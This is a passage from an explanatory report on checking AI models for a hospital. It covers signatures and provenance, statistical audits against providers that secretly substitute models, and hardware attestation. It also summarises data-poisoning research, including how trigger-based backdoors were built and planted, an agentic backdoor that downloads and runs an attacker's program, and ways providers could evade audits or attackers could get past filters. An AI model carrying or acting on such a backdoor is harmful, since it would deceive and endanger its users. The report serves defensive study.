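| Model hash | Recompute it from the files | Nothing further about which files these are |
| Author's signature | Compare the signer with the expected identity | Whether the author's statements are true |
| Model producer | Compare the name with the signer, if the producer signed | The name, if someone else wrote the record |
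| Base model | Repeat the conversion or compare the weights | Often, what happened in between |
| Dataset hash | Recompute it, if the dataset is available | That training used this dataset and no other |
| Dataset origin and cleaning | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Test scores | Rerun the test on the same files | Whether the training data contained the answers |

Signing the whole document prevents anyone from quietly altering it and makes the author answerable for it. The declared fields remain declarations.

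The G7 list is voluntary, whereas parallel obligations in the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July 2026, CISA and its partners abroad updated the general list for all software in their joint guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the updated list applies to AI software too, and organisations that buy software should request an SBOM. A hospital can therefore reasonably require one in its next purchasing contract. It may have to explain the request, since 62% of respondents to a 2025 survey by OpenSSF and its partners had little or no familiarity with the Cyber Resilience Act,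 the EU's law on the security of digital products. Readiness had not improved by 2026.

### How many models carry signatures

The tools for signing models are ready, but few publishers seem to use them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of the signing software on 4 April 2025. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signed every checkpoint of Granite 4.0, which it released on Hugging Face in October 2025, although IBM still describes signing as experimental in its instructions.

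OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach, an experiment in which Google's Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers didn't have to learn anything new, which matters because optional signing has a poor history. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, fewer than 2% of models used the hub's own commit-signing system, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. PyPI dropped its older signatures, partly because users couldn't verify many of them. The Hugging Face figure predates OMS and concerns a different kind of signature. There seems to be no later count, so the share of Hugging Face models that carry an OMS signature today is unknown, though probably small.

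Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures during download was still manual, even for publishers that sign everything. In July 2026, OpenSSF still listed automatic checks as future work for PyTorch and Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Until those checks are available, the hospital has to add the check to its own loading procedure.

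### Three cases

If an honest developer trains a model on data that somebody has poisoned and then signs the model, every signature and provenance check will correctly pass. The files are intact, the expected developer made and approved the model, and the build record accurately names the dataset. Finding the poisoning requires checks on the data or on the model's behaviour. Once someone has found it, they can use the dataset's hash to identify every other model whose record lists that dataset.

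In the second case, a thief takes over an account. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and a thief with such a token may be able to upload a model under the owner's name. If the owner signs with a separate identity, the thief can't produce the expected signature and the hospital's check fails, but the check passes if the thief has taken over the signing account. When models are signed automatically at upload, one stolen hub account is enough to both upload and sign a model. With Sigstore, the log records the thief's signature, but the developer has to notice the entry and warn users, and the signature remains mathematically valid. A hospital that pins its models and waits before updating is more likely to hear the warning in time.

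The third case is a valid signature from an unexpected identity. Anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an impostor could sign a fake model under their own address. Software that checked only whether the signature was valid would accept it. CoSAI therefore tells users to check the signer against their own policy before they check the files. IBM specifies both the email address and the identity provider for its Granite models. The hospital needs both because a different provider might vouch for the same address without good reason. It should get these details from the developer's own website, since an impostor could post details that match the fake signature on the download page.

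An unexpected signer may be legitimate. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. As with a volunteer's quantised copy, the signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the files are faithful to Meta's, though a hospital that trusts NVIDIA may accept the copy anyway. When the signer is unexpected, the hospital should stop the deployment, find out why the name differs, and add the new signer to its policy only if the explanation is sound.

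### Inferring lineage from the weights

Most models have no signed history. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and describes the record of who fine-tuned whose model as almost entirely "on the honor system". It gives the example of Reflection-70B, which its makers promoted in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune until other users compared the weights and found the claims didn't hold up. Such comparisons work because further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles the original.

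*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models are related. The test assumes that they are unrelated and generates many alternative versions of their weights that would be equally likely under that assumption, for example by shuffling the order of the neurons within a layer, which is arbitrary. If the real pair is more alike than nearly all the shuffled pairs, coincidence is a poor explanation. The test linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 even after 750 billion tokens of further training.

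Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report perfect separation on their benchmarks, with every related pair scoring higher than every unrelated one. Their method also distinguished real descendants from distilled models, which imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. On public Llama 2 checkpoints, it correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and seven correct rejections are statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 35%.

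Benchmarks understate how much false alarms matter. A test with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 2,900 wrong matches if it compared one model with all 2.9 million repositories. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst possible error, and its software gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. Other methods compare outputs instead of weights, which helps when the weights aren't available. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models agree more often than a set of unrelated control models do.

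The hospital can use these tests to catch a model whose claimed ancestry is false. They can't replace a signature, because a doctored copy of Llama still descends from Llama and would pass. Looking for smaller differences doesn't fully solve this, because Liu and Tsai found that honest quantisation varies enough between machines to hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and that a targeted edit could escape their statistical checks entirely. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly and comparing hashes.

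## Checking which model answers behind an API

The hospital can't hash the model it rents, so it must identify the model another way. Replies usually include a model name, but the provider's software fills it in and can put any name there. Asking the model directly is not much more reliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but rarely their size or precision, and that a hidden instruction to claim another identity generally worked. The hospital can instead compare the endpoint's behaviour with that of a model it trusts, or ask for evidence from the hardware.

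### What counts as substitution

Model substitution means answering a customer's requests with a different model from the one they are paying for, without telling them. The obvious motive is the difference in price between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents for its smaller GPT-6 Luna.

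A disclosed update isn't substitution, because the customer can read about it and test the new version. A host can fairly sell an 8-bit quantised copy if it labels it as one, but Cai and colleagues count it as substitution if the customer ordered the full-precision model. Some services openly route easy requests to a cheaper model, but a provider that does so secretly is substituting on part of its traffic.

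In a serving bug, the provider means to run the right model but runs it badly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates such cases from substitution because the provider considers the model to be the same throughout. The answers may be just as bad as with substitution, but the hospital would report a fault instead of alleging fraud.

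### Dated names and aliases

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one release. An alias, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever release the provider currently recommends, so the model behind it can change overnight, as can the files behind a Hugging Face branch. The hospital should use the dated name and repeat its own tests before switching to a newer release.

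A dated name fixes much less than a hash does. The provider promises at most to keep the same weights, and can still change the system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the customer's text), the filters on requests and answers, the default settings, the numerical precision, and the software and chips running the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates.

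### A test for two sets of answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so even an honest endpoint will answer the same question differently each time. Turning the randomness off doesn't solve this. When Cai and colleagues did so for 100 prompts, the output of commercial APIs never exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copies of the models. So a useful test has to compare sets of answers rather than individual ones.

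Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a procedure for doing so:

1. Choose the prompts, and fix the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
2. Collect equally many answers from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, such as the developer's own API or a pinned copy of an open-weight model.
3. Measure how far apart the two collections are.
4. Calculate how often two collections from the same model would be at least that far apart by chance. This is the p-value.
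5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%.

For the third step, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score for any two answers to the same prompt, and their preferred score counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The MMD then combines three averages:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two collections)

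If both collections come from the same model, answers are about as similar between collections as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the hospital asks each service four times to pick A or B. The reference gives A, A, A, B and the endpoint gives A, B, B, B. Within each collection, three of the six possible pairs of answers match, an average of 0.5. Between the collections, six of 16 pairs match, an average of 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

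To find the p-value, the hospital can pool the eight answers and split them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 34 give an MMD of 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 0.49 and there is no reason for alarm. If the hospital had collected 40 answers from each service in the same proportions, the p-value would be below one in 10,000. Real audits have far too many splits to try them all, so they use a random sample.

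The limit in the last step is the false-alarm rate. At 5%, a hospital that tests an endpoint every week will get two or three false alarms a year even if the endpoint always serves the right model, so it should repeat a failed test with fresh answers before accusing anyone. A pass is informative only if the test has a high chance of detecting a real difference (high power).

Miao and colleagues have made this kind of test very cheap. They ask the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit consists of five such questions asked 50 times each, or 250 requests. They use a chi-squared test to compare the answers to each question with 1,000 stored reference answers, then combine the five p-values into one. For the four models in their cost analysis, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time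 and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

### From the first audits to the resellers

Gao and colleagues first measured their test's power on known changes to five open-weight models. Using 25 Wikipedia passages and about ten continuations of each, the test detected quantised or watermarked versions in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected every swap to an unrelated model, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

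In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that an outsider could audit an endpoint for less than a dollar.

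Cai and colleagues then examined how well such tests work against a provider that wants to cheat. Quantisation was hard to detect: classifiers trained to distinguish 8-bit from full-precision output were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B scored almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at full precision (78.2%) and at 8 bits (77.8%). The MMD test detected quantisation of smaller models in fewer than 20% of trials, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap may come from how the two groups calculated p-values, since redistributing pooled answers can somewhat reduce the test's statistical power. The test did better on larger models, but it was no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version.

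Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, gave a much stronger signal. To use them, the auditor needs a copy of the real model and an API that returns log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

The most worrying results come from resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries the developers don't serve. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audited three. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a few chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

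When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model only 3% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But four of the 11 matches were to a larger or newer model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller wouldn't save money that way, and the tool may have confused closely related models. The other seven matches, to weaker or older models, are better evidence of cheating.

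For a hospital, the accuracy results are more worrying. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified the model at all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the drop. A service can evidently pass an identity check and still get most medical questions wrong, so the hospital needs to test accuracy separately, on questions like those its staff ask.

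*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a model tends to repeat the same answer, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. It flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, though two of the seven were near the threshold. Six of the flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models, whereas GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms. In the worst case, 47.9% of answers from a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference, compared with 4.3% when the researchers tested the reference against itself. Price was a useful warning sign. On the seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive one on only one.

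### Why honest hosts fail

A failed test shows a difference, but the difference may have an innocent cause. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared the same open-weight model at different hosts and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software.

Settings can matter even more. Fang and colleagues gave honest endpoints different role instructions, temperatures and background documents, and the test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged them in 29 of 30 trials. Fang and colleagues' own method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, although a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could also produce that result. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, modest changes such as asking for a particular answer format made the audit reject a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. The hospital should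 therefore send identical instructions and settings to the endpoint and the reference. That won't help if a reseller adds its own instructions, but the hospital might want to know about those too.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish harmless differences from dishonest model substitution. A different temperature shifts all the answers somewhat, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few very unusual ones. The method corrects for the overall shift, then counts the unusual answers that remain.

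Developers of open-weight models also want to find bad hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. In response, it released a testing tool, which it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The tool first checks that a host refuses any request to change certain fixed settings, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains. Five further tests cover reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, programming and the use of external tools.

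Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too much for most customers. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts that customers could consult instead. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the companies it would rank, and independent results would be more credible.

### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider may use a substitute model for just a fraction ε of requests. The number of queries needed to detect this depends on how much the substitute's answers differ from the real model's. If the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never gives, the number grows roughly as 1/ε. In one set of experiments, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed about eight queries when ε was 40% and 64 when it was 5%. If the two models give very similar answers, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples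 the queries needed.

A provider that recognises audit prompts can pass an audit of any length by sending those prompts to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fifty requests to pick a colour are easy to spot, and Miao and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference model and can reword them to look like ordinary requests. Their method still detected every substitution tested with each of the four alternative formats they tried, but the researchers claim no protection against a provider that recognises the questions perfectly. A provider could also fine-tune a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, which researchers have already demonstrated.

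The hospital's best audit prompts are probably its own staff's questions, sent from its normal account during normal hours. It can send a sample of them to the reference afterwards and compare the answers. If the provider tried to pass the audit by answering these prompts with the real model, it would have to use that model for the hospital's actual work. The hospital will have fewer repeated answers to the same question to compare, so the test will need more questions.

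### No reference, or a very rare change

If the hospital buys a closed model through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's API. If it buys directly from the developer, it has no independent copy and can only compare the endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these produce sometimes one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can alter how often each appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send random ones three times each and keep any that give different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only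 the text output. A new pattern of answers means that something has changed, though perhaps only the hardware. An unchanged pattern suggests that the model is the same as when monitoring began, but it could have been the wrong model then.

An audit can easily miss a change that affects only rare inputs. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, an audit of 250 random prompts has a 2.5% chance of including an affected prompt. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts, and one odd answer among so many would barely change the MMD. Retraining may be easier to detect because it tends to change unrelated answers as well. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A filter that acts only on certain requests could not be detected this way, because it would leave unrelated answers unchanged.

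### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation gives the customer a signed statement about the software on the provider's machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot ordinarily read or alter. Cai and colleagues built a service of this kind, which works roughly as follows:

1. An Intel or AMD processor starts a sealed virtual machine and hashes the core of its operating system and its start-up files. The result is called the measurement.
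2. A start-up program, which the measurement covers, checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks the hash of the weights and exchanges data with an NVIDIA GPU that has its own protected mode.
4. The software creates a key for secure connections. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the chipmaker has certified.
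5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that its connection uses the key from inside the sealed machine.

Without the final check, a reseller could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

The customer still has to trust the processor and GPU makers to have designed the protections properly and to guard their signing keys. Someone also has to read the published software and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. The hosting company physically controls the machine, and these protections are weaker if it is willing to tamper with the hardware.

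For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the hash that the software should find. Attestation also lets the developer of a closed model prove that a name always refers to the same weights without revealing them, whereas a dated name alone is only the developer's promise. The customer still has to trust the developer about which model those weights are. Attestation would also expose a change to the weights that affects only one prompt in a million, because the change would alter the hash. The measured software needs to include system prompts and filters too, or the provider can change them unnoticed.

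The protections slow the model modestly. With Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100, Cai and colleagues found that they cut the number of tokens per second by 15% for a single request but by only 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. The wait for the first token rose by 9% for a single request and 16% for 64. The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer attestation, which a dishonest provider has little reason to do.

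Cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust the chipmakers. The provider commits to one set of weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Creating the proof takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial in 2025, and there seems to be no published figure for a current leading model. For now, a hospital that must be sure of the weights can look for a host that offers attestation, or run an open-weight model itself.

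## Poisoned training data and checks on the data

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal that a model has learned from poisoned data. Data poisoning means deliberately planting material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Accidental errors, such as a mistyped dose in a discharge letter, are not poisoning, and neither is unintended bias, such as a collection of letters that nearly all concern elderly men. Both can do more harm than an attack, but ordinary testing has a fair chance of revealing them because nobody has tried to hide them.

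Prompt injection differs from poisoning in that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker puts instructions into something that a trained model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the effect ends when that text leaves the model's input. Poisoning changes the weights, so every copy of the model carries the behaviour.

### Where poison gets in

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page or leave a comment may contribute. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, often from contractors or vendors, each pairing a request with a good answer. Preference data records which of two answers to the same request a rater preferred, and is used to teach the model to favour answers of that kind. A dishonest rater could mark harmful answers as preferred whenever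 a request contains a trigger.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Since then, some website owners who object to AI training have begun feeding bad material to crawlers, the programs that collect training data. One service, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes, a "crawler tarpit", traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of three such installations in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found 564 distinct documents. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. The study did not measure the documents' effect on any model.

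### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained every combination three times.

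Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains how the team made each document:

1. Take the opening of a real document, up to 1,000 characters long.
2. Add the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets.
3. Add 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. In this experiment, a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text.

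The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the larger model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

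The researchers then took a half-trained public model, Pythia 6.9B, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. For the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed does depend on the training settings. In one series of experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, to a sixteenth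 of its highest value.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. More pretraining on clean text slowly eroded the German backdoor. Fine-tuning on 100 German questions with English answers cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But those examples counteracted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples as well.

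The study also tested only simple behaviours that do little harm, namely gibberish and a change of language. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### What the follow-ups found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous backdoor. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the model was supposed to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The largest model downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test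 requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models almost never issued the download command, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

The backdoor survived a realistic course of later training, which settles one question that Souly and colleagues had left open. But a 0.1% share of this corpus was about 500,000 short documents, so the result doesn't show that 250 are enough for such an attack. In a single training run, the researchers also tried 2,500 documents with the largest model and a different trigger, a rare string of punctuation. The agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

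Other planted behaviours fade after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to under 3 points.

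For fine-tuning, the evidence mostly suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed varies enormously. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. The attack in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

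In one clear exception, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, harmless-looking answers from another model instructed to love a particular person, country or religion. The trained models picked up the preference, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

I would therefore treat the figure of 250 as reliable for one easy behaviour. I think the claim that the number needed does not depend on corpus size is well supported for simple triggers but unproven for complex ones.

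### Why a count is worse than a percentage

If an attack needs 0.1% of the training data, a larger corpus makes it harder. For the 260-billion-token corpus, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would be about 6 million documents. If the attack needs only 250 documents regardless of corpus size, adding clean text doesn't dilute the poison enough to matter, and a larger corpus draws on more websites where an attacker could put those documents.

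Percentages still govern general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the loss of quality on clean text as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

They found that Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. The damage shrinks as ε shrinks, so an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse has to produce more material as the corpus grows, whereas someone planting a simple backdoor doesn't. This also helps explain why poisoned models perform normally on standard tests, since 250 documents are too few to affect overall quality.

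### The arithmetic of a filter

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 250 gets 25 into the training data, too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. But the attacker can get 250 through by planting 2,500. In general, getting *n* documents past a filter that catches a share *r* takes *n* ÷ (1 − *r*) attempts, so getting 250 past a 99% filter takes 25,000, and past a 99.9% filter 250,000. These filters make the attack more expensive but don't rule it out, and a language model can write 2,500 documents cheaply.

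The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught. But an attacker can run the publicly available filters first and plant only the documents that pass.

The filter will also flag some good documents by mistake. If the corpus contains 100 million good documents and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, discarding everything flagged loses 100,000 good documents. Losing one in a thousand hardly matters, unless the losses fall mainly on one language or subject. Checking the flagged documents by hand is much less practical than discarding them. Of 100,225 flagged documents, only 225 would be poisoned, about one in 445. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person about 1,670 hours, most of a working year.

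Real filters can have much higher false-alarm rates. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and captions, caught 98.4% of poison on average across 19 test collections and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean data. At those rates, it would discard 5.4 million of the 100 million good documents, and an attacker would need to submit about 15,600 poisoned documents to get 250 through.

### Checks that don't read the text

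Dataset hashes address a weakness in how researchers used to share large image collections. A collection such as LAION-400M was a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images later. By then, some of the domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

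The remedy is to publish a hash of each item next to its address, so that users can reject anything that has changed since the maintainer indexed it. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures, and it accepts anything that was already bad when the maintainer indexed it. For a text dataset distributed as files, the hospital can hash the files, as it does with a model.

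Source records, which state where each document came from and when, also help developers clean up a dataset. Zhang and colleagues found their 564 documents because people had disclosed the relevant web addresses on Reddit. A developer that keeps the address of every document can search for those addresses and delete the matching documents. Without the addresses, it would have to recognise the documents from their text. Developers can also use source records in advance, for instance to give less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously. No one seems to have measured how much poison this would keep out.

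Waiting before using new content makes some sources safer. Volunteers undo vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes on average, but datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could change an article just before its turn, and the snapshot would keep the poisoned text even after volunteers corrected the article. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Visiting articles in random order makes the timing hard to guess, and holding back recent edits gives volunteers time to remove bad ones. Waiting doesn't help with sources that nobody moderates, such as abandoned blogs.

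Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments planted on other websites would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of a real curation pipeline. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. However, Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 38 words, compared with about 1,680 tokens for the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, so 250 comments might not be enough.

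The filters in that simulation removed most pages with comments, whatever the comments said, so they were not really detecting poison. Only 7.2% of the unaltered pages passed. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recently added material. Removing all comments would completely prevent poisoning through them, but it would also remove the genuine ones.

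### Checks that read the text

Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so. It stops an attacker who posts one document 250 times, but not one who varies the text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicates did not change how many planted comments survived. Hu and colleagues generated their poison from combinations of 10,000 technical topics and up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages, so there would be few near-copies to find.

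Anomaly filters look for text that differs from the rest. They range from counts of unusual words to a second language model that judges each example. How well they work depends almost entirely on how unusual the poisoned text looks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes documents that teach a model a secret response to a prompt that never appears in the training data. The researchers did not try to disguise these documents, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them.

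Zhang and colleagues examined code from Poison Fountain. By their count, 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The samples still passed a standard curation pipeline almost as often as real code did, because the pipeline checks the form of code, not whether it is correct. Tarpit pages usually failed text curation until the researchers put a full stop at the end of each paragraph.

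| Poison | Filter | Poison removed | Clean material removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisguised documents (*Winter Soldier*) | Quality classifier | 100% | not reported |
| Examples with a strange trigger word (Draganov and colleagues) | Word counts | 100% | 0% |
| The same examples | Language model as judge | 100% | 6.0% |
| Tarpit pages (Zhang and colleagues) | Text curation | 83.6% | not reported |
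| Tarpit pages with added full stops | Text curation | 8.1% | not reported |
| Poison Fountain code (Zhang and colleagues) | Code curation | 6.4% | 5.0% |
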